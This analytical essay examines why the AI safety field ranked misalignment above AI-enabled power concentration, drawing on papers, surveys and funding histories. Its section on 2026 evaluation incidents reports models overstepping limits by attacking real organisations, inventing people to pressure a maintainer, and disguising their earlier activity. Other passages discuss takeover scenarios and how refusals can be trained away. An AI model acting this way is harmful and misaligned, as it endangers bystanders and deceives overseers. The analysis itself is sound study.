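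There is also a case for not working on power concentration. A single AI developer without rivals would feel less pressure to neglect safety, so concentrated power might make misalignment less likely. Hadshar replies that the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless. She also worries that work on the problem could backfire. Publicity might inspire ambitious people to seek power or start a scramble for it, and government oversight that restrains a company might make it easier for officials to seize power instead. She therefore advises most people to keep the danger in mind for now rather than work on it directly. This is unusual advice about a neglected problem, and it shows that adding people to such a problem doesn't always help.

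When Hadshar announced the guide in *New 80k problem profile*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving commented that the danger seemed at least as great as AI takeover. The grantmaker noted that effective altruists and AI safety researchers had historically focused more on misalignment, and added, "I'm not sure if that choice has held up."

### A reason or a justification?

The formula came too late to guide the founders. The 80,000 Hours article that sets it out dates mostly from 2017, according to *A framework for comparing global problems*, sixteen years after Yudkowsky's plan for Friendly AI. The founders could still have chosen a problem because nobody else was working on it, without using a formula. However, *Against neglectedness* doubts that Bostrom's institute worried about AI because other academics did not, and says there were reasonable independent arguments for the concern.

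The change in 2025 is also hard to explain by neglectedness alone. Few people worked on AI-enabled power grabs in 2016 either, so the formula already gave a reason to recommend work on them. 80,000 Hours says that more issues came into view as AI advanced, which means that its staff had come to see the danger as larger or more urgent. Misalignment had meanwhile become much less neglected. If 100 people had joined about 30 researchers in 2015, the gain would have been about 1.5, compared with 0.1 if they join 1,000 today. This gave newcomers a reason to work on something other than misalignment, but it did not favor power grabs over other neglected problems.

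Neglectedness explains well why effective altruists chose AI over climate change and left general political reform to others, but it explains poorly why they chose misalignment over AI-enabled power grabs, since both were neglected. Fear of making things worse appears more clearly in what people wrote about power. Karnofsky worried about hasty regulation, Yudkowsky about a quarrel over whose values would win, and Hadshar about a scramble for control. Yet that fear cannot fully explain the preference either, because publicity about superintelligence could also encourage a race to build it. Anyone who accepted a risk of making things worse to work on misalignment, but not to work on power, probably thought misalignment was the worse danger or easier to address.

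## Whether misalignment was simply the worse danger

The founders may have put misalignment ahead of power concentration because it was the worse danger. If so, anyone who compared the two carefully would have made the same choice, whatever their politics or training. Defenders of the founders' ranking can argue that extinction is worse than tyranny and is irreversible, whereas people have overthrown or outlived many tyrants. They can also argue that who steers an AI matters only if someone can steer it.

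### How much of the future each would cost

Extinction is worse than almost any tyranny, but misalignment and power concentration could each have a range of outcomes. In their philosophy paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that an AI takeover might end in extinction or leave people alive with no control over their future. Tyrannies also vary, from dull one-party rule to cruelty that some people would consider worse than extinction.

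One way to compare misalignment and power concentration is to multiply the probability of each by the share of the future's value it would destroy.

| Outcome | Probability | Share of value lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI destroys everything | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Permanent tyranny, milder | 20% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Permanent tyranny, harsher | 20% | 60% | 0.12 |
| Tyranny that falls after a century | 20% | 0.4% | 0.0008 |

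Misalignment has the larger expected loss if a permanent tyranny would destroy 40% of the future's value, but tyranny has the larger one if it would destroy 60%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and two people with the same evidence could disagree simply because one cares more about freedom. The figure for misalignment is also open to dispute. If half of all AI takeovers left people alive with half the future's value intact, the average loss would be 75% and the expected loss 0.075, slightly less than for a tyranny that destroys 40%.

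The last row is for a future that would otherwise last 10,000 years and a tyranny that destroys 40% of the value of one century. On those assumptions misalignment is 125 times worse, so the case for putting it first depends heavily on whether tyrannies end. That matters much less to someone who counts only people alive today, because nearly all of them would die before a century of tyranny ended, and it would harm them about as much as a permanent one.

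Caplan took comfort from how briefly the main totalitarian regimes had lasted, but a regime that relied on AI might lack the weaknesses that ended them. 80,000 Hours expects people who gained power through AI to use the same advantage to keep it. Such a regime could still fall if its leaders quarrelled or its machines stopped obeying, whereas extinction could not be reversed. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to put misalignment first, but a weaker one than the history of dictatorships would suggest. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk already covered permanent harms short of extinction, so a founder who accepted it could not treat every tyranny as temporary.

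The ranking also depends on how likely alignment is to succeed. If the owners of an obedient superintelligence have a 30% chance of becoming tyrants, and tyranny would destroy half as much value as AI takeover, then tyranny is the larger expected loss when alignment is more than 87% likely to succeed.

### Whether steering has to come first

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that people cannot carry out a long plan for domination with an AI system they do not control. The danger from an AI's owners therefore arises only after somebody has made some progress on alignment.

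This is an argument about the order of work. Suppose engineers will need 20 years to learn to align a superintelligence, and designing safeguards against its owners and getting them into law will take 15. Work on the safeguards then has to start within five years. If everyone waits until alignment is finished, the owners will have an obedient superintelligence for 15 years before the safeguards exist. The argument does not settle how to divide researchers between the two jobs, which depends on how hard each job is and how much an extra person would add.

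The order may not be strict either, because alignment comes in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a partly aligned system might be obedient enough for a single catastrophic act of misuse and still be capable of turning on its owners later.

### When alignment helps the wrong people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mainly argue that some ways of aligning AI increase the danger from the people who control it. They also expect misalignment to be catastrophic in a machine that surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. They compare building such a machine without understanding its goals to learning that vastly superior aliens are on their way to Earth. The aliens might be peaceful, but people need such particular conditions to flourish that most goals the aliens might have would be bad for us.

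They begin with the philosopher Simon Friederich's argument that a completely aligned AI does whatever its operators want, including dominating everyone else. They reply that this depends on whose goals the AI serves. If it serves everyone whose interests count morally, there is no excluded group for it to dominate. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition was an attempt at this inclusive kind of alignment. They conclude that alignment does not logically entail danger from an AI's owners, and they prefer to speak of a tradeoff that researchers have to investigate for each alignment technique.

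Alignment techniques can also serve other goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. This makes the model more helpful and honest, which also makes it more useful to somebody planning an attack. Developers also train it to refuse dangerous requests, but a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. Another technique, representation engineering, finds patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty and strengthens them. An engineer could also use it to make the model less honest.

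How much this matters depends on who has access. Anyone who can message a model can try to talk it out of its refusals, but only people who can retrain it or access its internals can use the more powerful methods. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by a model's designers the most straightforward case, since the designers have full access and are experts at changing its behaviour. A government could also force the designers to misuse the model.

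The conflict is especially clear with corrigibility, a common goal of safety research. A corrigible system lets people correct its goals if they got them wrong the first time, but it would also let a new owner give it entirely different goals. Similarly, a system that follows its owner's changing wishes is less likely to drift out of control than one with fixed goals, but it is more useful to someone plotting to take power, because a long plot requires many changes of instruction. A highly capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse might refuse to help, but few customers want an assistant that refuses, and its designers might have trained that goal into it imperfectly.

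The paper examines only a few techniques, and much of its evidence comes from people tricking chatbots. Misuse also includes terrorism, which need not concentrate power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they name measures that should reduce both dangers, such as slowing the race between developers, outside risk assessments and legal liability for harm. They also think work on robustness (reliable behaviour under unusual or hostile inputs) is less likely to help plotters. Their argument weakens the idea that nearly all the effort could safely go to alignment, because progress on it may bring the other danger closer, but it does not show that early researchers should have left alignment alone.

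### Which takeover would be worse

Tom Davidson of Forethought compared the two outcomes in a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), and leaned towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. He started from the claim that AI models were already kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward only good behaviour and can watch a model far more closely than society can watch a person.

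However, most people and most AI systems would not seize power, so Davidson compared only those that would. This could reverse the result, because the values of future AI systems are much harder to predict. Suppose we score values so that zero is neutral, and that AI systems average 20 with a standard deviation of 40, while people average 10 with a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a normal distribution and only those below zero seize power, the AI systems that do so average about −26, which is worse than the average of about −5 for the people who do.

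Davidson thought this picture somewhat misleading, because whether someone seizes power may depend less on their ultimate goals than on whether they respect laws and other people's freedom. An AI could lack that restraint and still want a future that people would recognise as good. Human usurpers are likely to be unusually callous and self-obsessed, and they may also be sadistic or vengeful, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to be. They might behave better once they were secure and had everything they wanted. But Davidson also worried that a human ruler who didn't take a superintelligence's advice would make enormous mistakes that the superintelligence would avoid.

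The weakest part of Davidson's argument is the step from today's chatbots to future systems. He acknowledged that developers were likely to train future models mostly on automated tasks that reward success, and less on kindness and honesty. Such systems might waste much of the future on things nobody values. His comparison also leaves out how likely each kind of takeover is, so someone who agreed with him about which is worse could still work on AI takeover because it seemed more likely.

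One reader of the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalled in the comments that the question had been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering. The reader also recalled that various LessWrong members had considered it and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. If that is right, at least some people put misalignment first after thinking about which danger was worse, though the reader did not say whether those discussions took place in the founding years.

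### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models attacked real people and organisations while their developers or outside evaluators were testing their hacking skills. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The instructions for each exercise stated that the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

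Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July and noted that OpenAI had reported an escape from a test environment nine days earlier. Anthropic at first regarded its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

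Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it continued. Mythos 5 stopped in reruns only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

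The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a separate case in July. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers ran a challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs a model went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but it judged that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

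The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so this was not an escape. Some instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits, but the model went beyond those limits in other runs where it had everything it needed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, looked for the cause of the attack on the software project by recreating the moment before it, with simulated tools in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not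 to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that this would harm real people. Some models may have noticed that they were in a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

The incidents are good evidence that misaligned behaviour is real, at least if alignment means, as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) defines it, that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people have set. They are weaker evidence for the founders' particular fear. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. In the British case, Mythos 5 did edit its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but it was still working on the challenge. The behaviour resembles the early thought experiments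 in that the model treated other people as obstacles or tools in completing a task, but nothing in it suggests a plan to disempower humanity.

The incidents also weaken Davidson's premise that current models are reliably nice, though they fit his worry about training that rewards success at tasks. They give little reason to worry less about power concentration, because a model that pursues its assigned task even when this harms bystanders could be useful to a plotter who assigns the task. The testers could also switch off safeguards that ordinary users could not, and a company's leaders presumably could too.

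### What the founders had reason to believe

Testers confirmed the danger in 2026, but that cannot explain why Yudkowsky chose to work on it 25 years earlier. People sometimes make correct predictions for poor reasons, so the merits of the case explain the early priority given to misalignment only if the founders had good reasons at the time and acted on them.

The founders had good reasons to take misalignment seriously, some of them as old as Wiener's 1960 essay. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung credit Omohundro's papers of 2007 and 2008 and Bostrom's work of 2012 and 2014 with the most influential case that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. By then Yudkowsky's institute had been working on friendly AI for years. These arguments therefore could not have been the original reason for prioritizing misalignment, though they could have strengthened that priority and attracted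 new people to it.

The founders had weaker reasons for ranking misalignment far above tyranny. Yudkowsky assumed that people with bad intentions would probably be bad engineers too, which was a guess about character. Bostrom gave the two dangers about equal space in 2002 and shifted his emphasis towards misalignment over the next 12 years, while he was developing his own arguments about what a superintelligence would want. We would expect that shift if his arguments had persuaded him, but it came after Yudkowsky had set the course of his own institute.

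In 2005, historians could support the worry about concentrated power with dozens of documented tyrannies, though none had lasted for ever, while the case for misaligned superintelligence consisted of reasoning about machines that did not exist. The founders gave that reasoning a great deal of weight, and events have partly supported it. But a historian who accepted that superintelligence was coming might still have trusted the record of what people do with power more than a theory of how machines would behave.

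## How people from other backgrounds ranked the dangers

If the founders' backgrounds led them to put misalignment first, people with other backgrounds should have ranked the dangers differently. Some evidence comes from eminent computer scientists outside the founders' circle who wrote about where AI might lead. The rest comes from surveys, which cover many more people but were mostly done after 2014.

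### Turing, Russell, Hinton and Bengio

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) quotes Alan Turing's warning, from a 1951 talk, that intelligent machines would eventually "take control". Turing died in 1954, so he cannot have taken this worry from the founders of AI safety. In the same talk he mentioned Samuel Butler, whose own warning dated from 1863. Turing thought that once machines could think at all, they would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but did not discuss what a government might do with such machines.

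Turing broke codes for the British state during the war. If experience of the state were enough to make a mathematician think about power, as Wiener's case might suggest, Turing should have raised the subject. One short talk is weak evidence of what he thought about power, but it does show that someone could fear losing control to machines without the influence of Silicon Valley or libertarian politics. Turing was also linked to the founders' ideas through his wartime colleague I. J. Good.

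Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Its first edition, in 1995, ended with the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. The third edition, in 2009, cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro, so Russell's later work was not independent of theirs. In 2014 he wrote an article for the *Independent* with three physicists, including Stephen Hawking. They argued that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can control it. Russell later campaigned against autonomous weapons, partly because they would let a few people kill on a huge scale without an army. He took both dangers seriously but associated them with different stages of the technology.

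Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, shifted his emphasis from political misuse of AI to machines taking over. The *New Yorker* reported in 2015 that he had told Bostrom he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. At the time he thought the most advanced AI was more than fifty years away. By 2023 he thought it might be much closer, and he left Google to speak freely about the danger of a takeover. He had come to believe that digital networks might learn better than brains, because thousands of copies can share whatever each one learns. He did not reach the worry about takeover in isolation, since he had known of the founders' argument for years, but the argument alone had not made him put that danger first.

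Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, also already knew the argument before he made it his main concern in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That year he proposed in the *Journal of Democracy* that a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries work on defences against rogue AI, partly to prevent any one government or company from holding so much power. He later chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which distinguishes cases where AI systems actively undermine human control from cases where people hand over decisions they can no longer oversee. According to the report, researchers have given most attention to systems that undermine control without being designed to.

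Hinton, like Wiener, changed his emphasis after he changed his mind about what machines could do, which supports the explanation based on forecasts. Critics can answer that Russell, Hinton and Bengio all spoke publicly about power as well as control, whereas the founders' institutes built a research programme only on control. But the three men wrote on these subjects mostly after 2014, when companies and governments already used AI widely and the dangers from its owners were easier to see.

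All four of these scientists came from mathematics or computing, so their cases cannot show whether training in politics or law would have made a difference.

### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This one covered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and included specialists in policy, ethics and risk management as well as technical researchers. About 45% worked at universities and only 4% at leading AI companies.

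For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Someone who put 20 points on minor harm, 30 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic would give the risk an average severity of 3.5. The experts did this once on the assumption that nobody added new safeguards for AI, and again on the assumption that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These are the results for misalignment and the risks most relevant to it:

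| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | below 3.44 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe are practically the same for power centralisation and misalignment, since the 95% interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. They expected mitigations to help slightly less with power centralisation than with misalignment. One expert explained that the organisations building AI are often the best placed to profit from it, so their advantage reinforces itself, and technical measures alone can do little to prevent this.

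The two figures come from different groups, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation, compared with 125 in misalignment. People often specialise in what worries them, so each group may have overrated the risk it knew best. A separate question avoids this problem, because every expert saw all 24 risks and could choose up to three as top concerns. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Misalignment was not among the five most popular choices.

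These results are quite different from the founders' priorities, but the experts were answering a different question. The study defines power centralisation as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. This includes forms of concentrated power that don't involve anyone taking over a state. One expert supported a high rating by pointing out that the ten largest companies made up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Another worried that established firms would squeeze out new AI laboratories and wipe out their investors.

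"Catastrophic" also covers very different outcomes, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, permanent authoritarian rule and a threat to humanity's existence. An expert might see a 10% chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone and an 18% chance that concentrated power will cost the economy more than $100 billion. That expert would give concentrated power the higher chance of catastrophe on the form, but would still rather prevent extinction. The scale therefore can't be used to test the argument that misalignment deserves priority because it is more severe. It may also understate the harm of tyranny, since Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

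The five-year limit probably also raises the ranking of power concentration. Companies and governments can already use AI to increase their power, whereas the founders feared a superintelligence that might be decades away. One expert thought that many narrow AI agents pursuing slightly wrong goals were more likely within five years than a single superintelligence. That would make harms from misalignment more frequent but smaller.

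Some panel members also had links to the founders or their ideas. One chose misalignment as a top concern for "classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons", and another worked at the institute Yudkowsky had founded. About 68% of the panel were men and 79% were from Europe or North America. If the founders' influence raised the score for misalignment, a panel without it might have ranked power concentration clearly higher. But by late 2025 people in AI safety were talking about power concentration much more than before, so contact with the field could have raised either score.

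### Two older surveys

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports a survey of people inside the field, carried out in August 2020, five years before the Delphi panel met. The survey went to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, including Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause.

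Three of the survey's scenarios involved misalignment. In one, a single hostile system quickly took over the world, as in *Superintelligence*. In another, many systems learned to seek influence and eventually pushed people aside. In the third, which came from Christiano, people gradually lost control to systems with easily measured goals. The survey also covered deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI.

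The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for anything else. The averages for the five were somewhat higher, at 15% to 18% each, which adds up to 45% to 54% for the three misalignment scenarios and 30% to 36% for war and misuse. Even the founders' institutional successors thought misalignment less than twice as likely as war and misuse together. The imbalance was much larger among the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified, where at least seven were on misaligned goals for every one on coups and political destabilisation.

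This comparison is rough, because war and misuse include much besides seizing power, and the papers come from a wider group of authors. But it suggests that how likely researchers thought each danger was does not fully explain what they worked on. Tractability and neglectedness may account for part of the difference.

The researchers were very unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Sixty-nine percent said they now thought the takeover scenario in *Superintelligence* was less likely than when they joined the field. This may be partly because most of the alternative scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years.

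*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people further from the founders. The survey went to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues in October 2023, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. Respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 73%. The spread of false information ranked first with 86%, and worsening inequality had 71%. The scenario of a powerful AI with the wrong goals was not among the five that drew the most concern.

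Mainstream AI researchers thus seem to have been more worried about authoritarian use than about misaligned goals. Their answers do not show which they thought worse, because people can be very concerned about something that is likely but only moderately harmful. The question was also about rulers who already have power, so the answers are little evidence of how much they worried about a company or a general trying to seize it.

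After reading a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced machine does exactly what you ask for instead of what you want, 54% of the same researchers called this misalignment problem very important or one of the most important in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on at the time, so a researcher could accept much of the founders' argument and still choose a different priority.

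### What a difference between panels proves

The wording of a question can change the answers as much as the choice of people does. Grace and colleagues asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely the same outcome was to result from people being unable to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, although this is just one way AI advances could cause that outcome. Both groups came from the same pool of researchers, so differences in background can hardly explain the gap. It is also much larger than the gap between power and misalignment in the Delphi study.

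A person's field seems to matter too. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller carried out in 2012–2014. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at about 7%. This fits the idea that the founders' taste for philosophy made them more worried about superintelligence. But people who already found the danger plausible may have been more likely to enter those fields or to answer the survey, and respondents did not compare misalignment with tyranny.

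Some people may rank misalignment low because they have never come across the argument for worrying about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Reading about the idea may have made some people worried, or worried people may have been more inclined to read about it. In either case, a panel may rank misalignment low without having considered the founders' reasons.

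Comparing researchers by where they studied is slightly cleaner, because Grace and colleagues could use answers to the same questions in the same survey. On the questions about extinction, researchers with first degrees from Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those with first degrees from North America and Europe. If fear of AI catastrophe came mainly from Western technology culture, we would expect the opposite. However, these questions covered extinction from any cause involving AI, so they don't show how anyone ranked misalignment against concentrated power.

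The surveys are good evidence that people can take AI's dangers seriously without putting misalignment far ahead of power concentration. They give little reason to think that the founders' backgrounds led them to put it far ahead, because the panels also differed in the questions they answered, the arguments they knew and the AI systems they had seen. Isolating the effect of background would have required giving political scientists and computer scientists the same arguments and forecasts in about 2005 and asking both groups which danger they would work on.

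## How the first agenda was passed on

Most people who work on AI safety today joined after 2014. If they put misalignment first because the founders did, they must have learned that priority from the founders somehow, probably through jobs, grants, books and friendships.

### Four channels

The fullest study of how this happens is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing and judging knowledge. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the work began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving money to the field through his FTX Future Fund. The researchers wanted to see how the money would affect a small, close-knit community. They looked at who received the fund's grants, at web forums and at 80,000 Hours'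 job board. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, a close observation of how a community lives and works.

Ahmed and colleagues found that four activities hold the AI safety community together: online community-building (career advice and forums), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They studied how the community develops and maintains itself, not why it feared one danger more than another. They largely left out neighbouring communities such as AI ethics, so the study can't show whether AI safety passes on its ideas more faithfully than other fields do. But each of the four activities could pass on a view of which danger matters most to people who hadn't formed that view themselves.

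Career advice passes on the first agenda most directly. 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems and lists vacancies for people who want to work on them, so a reader can accept the ranking and find an employer on the same site. Forums pass the agenda on more slowly, through what their members reward. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* explains that writers who want to join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and that a job in alignment is not enough. Members who think of AI safety as alignment will probably trust an essay on a machine's goals more readily than one on constitutional courts.

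Forecasters need questions with definite answers. They can estimate when human-level AI will arrive or how likely extinction is, but it is hard to date the point at which a parliament lost its power. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that the methods of effective altruists may underweight dangers with complicated causes. In their example, human rights violations erode democracy, the loss of democracy makes co-operation fail, and society is then unable to deal with threats to its existence. If each of the three links has a 50% chance of holding, the whole chain has a chance of only 12.5%. They admit that nobody has yet shown how common this bias is. Forecasters can also ask about power, as Caplan did in 2008 when he estimated the probability of lasting tyranny. But their usual question, how likely disaster is, has spread to politicians. According to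 Hendrix, Senator Chuck Schumer asked each participant at a forum on AI for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to disaster.

A research paper gives the next student a problem, a method and a result to improve on. Supervisors and donors also have their own reasons to keep a topic going. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on the popularity of interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

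Prizes leave entrants even less choice, because the organisers set the problem. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered money for ways to make an AI system report what it believes instead of what people would approve of. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. A similar prize for ways to stop a president from misusing a robot army might have drawn many of the same people.

### Money

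For most of the period, one foundation, Open Philanthropy, supplied much of the money for this work. According to the 2026 chronology of AI safety, its grants for technical safety rose almost 70-fold, from $1.19 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021. Karnofsky had favoured such work partly because its problems were well defined. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving and is the main funder of Transformer, which reports that the foundation has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for advanced AI.

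The foundation also pays for recruitment. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya, a grantmaker there, says that the team responsible for finding and training people gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its 11 staff make up a third of the foundation's grantmakers on AI. In 2023 the team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. These are some of their answers:

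| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |

At most 15% of respondents named either founder's writing. If the founders shaped the priorities of the rest, they mostly did so through other people. The survey covered dangers besides AI, and the foundation ran it partly to evaluate its own grants. The answers are about careers, so they don't show how anyone ranked misalignment against tyranny.

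A grant can also recruit people who don't share the donor's priorities. Ahmed noticed that some computer science professors used FTX money to buy time away from teaching and saw it as a grant like any other. The community lost one of its largest donors when FTX went bankrupt in late 2022 but kept growing, so it evidently did not depend on a single source of money.

Donors from outside the community made different choices. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI. In *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc calls them progressive and notes that their focus areas include democracy, labour and security, and that none mentions alignment. The founder explanation predicts this pattern, since people from another background had a comparable budget and chose other problems. But these donors may not have expected superintelligence, in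 which case their forecasts could explain the difference equally well.

### What newcomers read

In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that newcomers usually began with blogs and then read a small canon of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and the distant future. *Superintelligence* gave much more space to misalignment than to power concentration. So did 80,000 Hours until 2025, and one in five of Asya's respondents named it as a main influence. A student who relied on these sources would have read that AI might help someone seize power, but would have learned much more about misaligned machines.

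Marius Hobbhahn is one example from the career histories that Asya collected. Someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He later decided that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its makers' goals, and he founded Apollo Research to test for it.

Other newcomers were drawn by the people. A student called Adam joined a reading group on AI safety at Harvard, thought the people there were extremely cool and made most of his close friends through it. Ahmed kept meeting people who wore effective altruism merchandise and said they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. People who join mainly for their friends have less reason to check the group's ranking of dangers, and may risk those friendships by attacking it.

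But Adam had believed since childhood that superintelligence would be frightening if anyone built it. Max, also in the collection, decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, without knowing that anyone was working on the problem. Both were already worried when they found the community, which gave them colleagues and a career. Nor did everyone who joined accept the standard view. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition to it than expected.

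### Ngo's account from inside

Richard Ngo has made the most sustained criticism of this culture from within it. In 2024, while working at OpenAI, he argued that the AI safety community was "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its own power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students and prefers to give jobs and grants to people who worry about AI risk.

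Ngo gave several reasons, including the community's concern with results and its sense of urgency. He also thought the community focused unusually heavily on elites with similar motives, partly because it was young, the risks were abstract and there was a founder effect. He used the founder effect to help explain this focus on elites, and did not apply it to the choice between misalignment and tyranny.

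One reader defended the preference for people who worry about AI, arguing that anyone who dismisses the risk probably lacks some important competence. Another suggested that people who take very abstract ideas seriously are usually worse at operating in complicated, fast-moving situations. If so, a field that hires for concern about superintelligence will tend to miss people who know from experience how officials and generals behave.

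A year later, in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) divided the movement's history into three periods. From 2005 to 2013 it worked out its ideas, then it built organisations, and now it affects national politics and the world economy. He thought the first period had needed people who would question accepted assumptions, while the present one also needs people who understand the forces that shape whole societies. He complained that effective altruists think about AI's distant future but treat the next 20 years of politics as less relevant. He then offered his own political theory, warning that it took him "a long way outside my domain of expertise".

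Even in this talk, Ngo tied his warning about concentrated power to misalignment. He suggested that one way the movement might do harm was by centralising power over AI, which could create the conditions for a takeover by AI, but he did not mention a takeover by the people who held that power.

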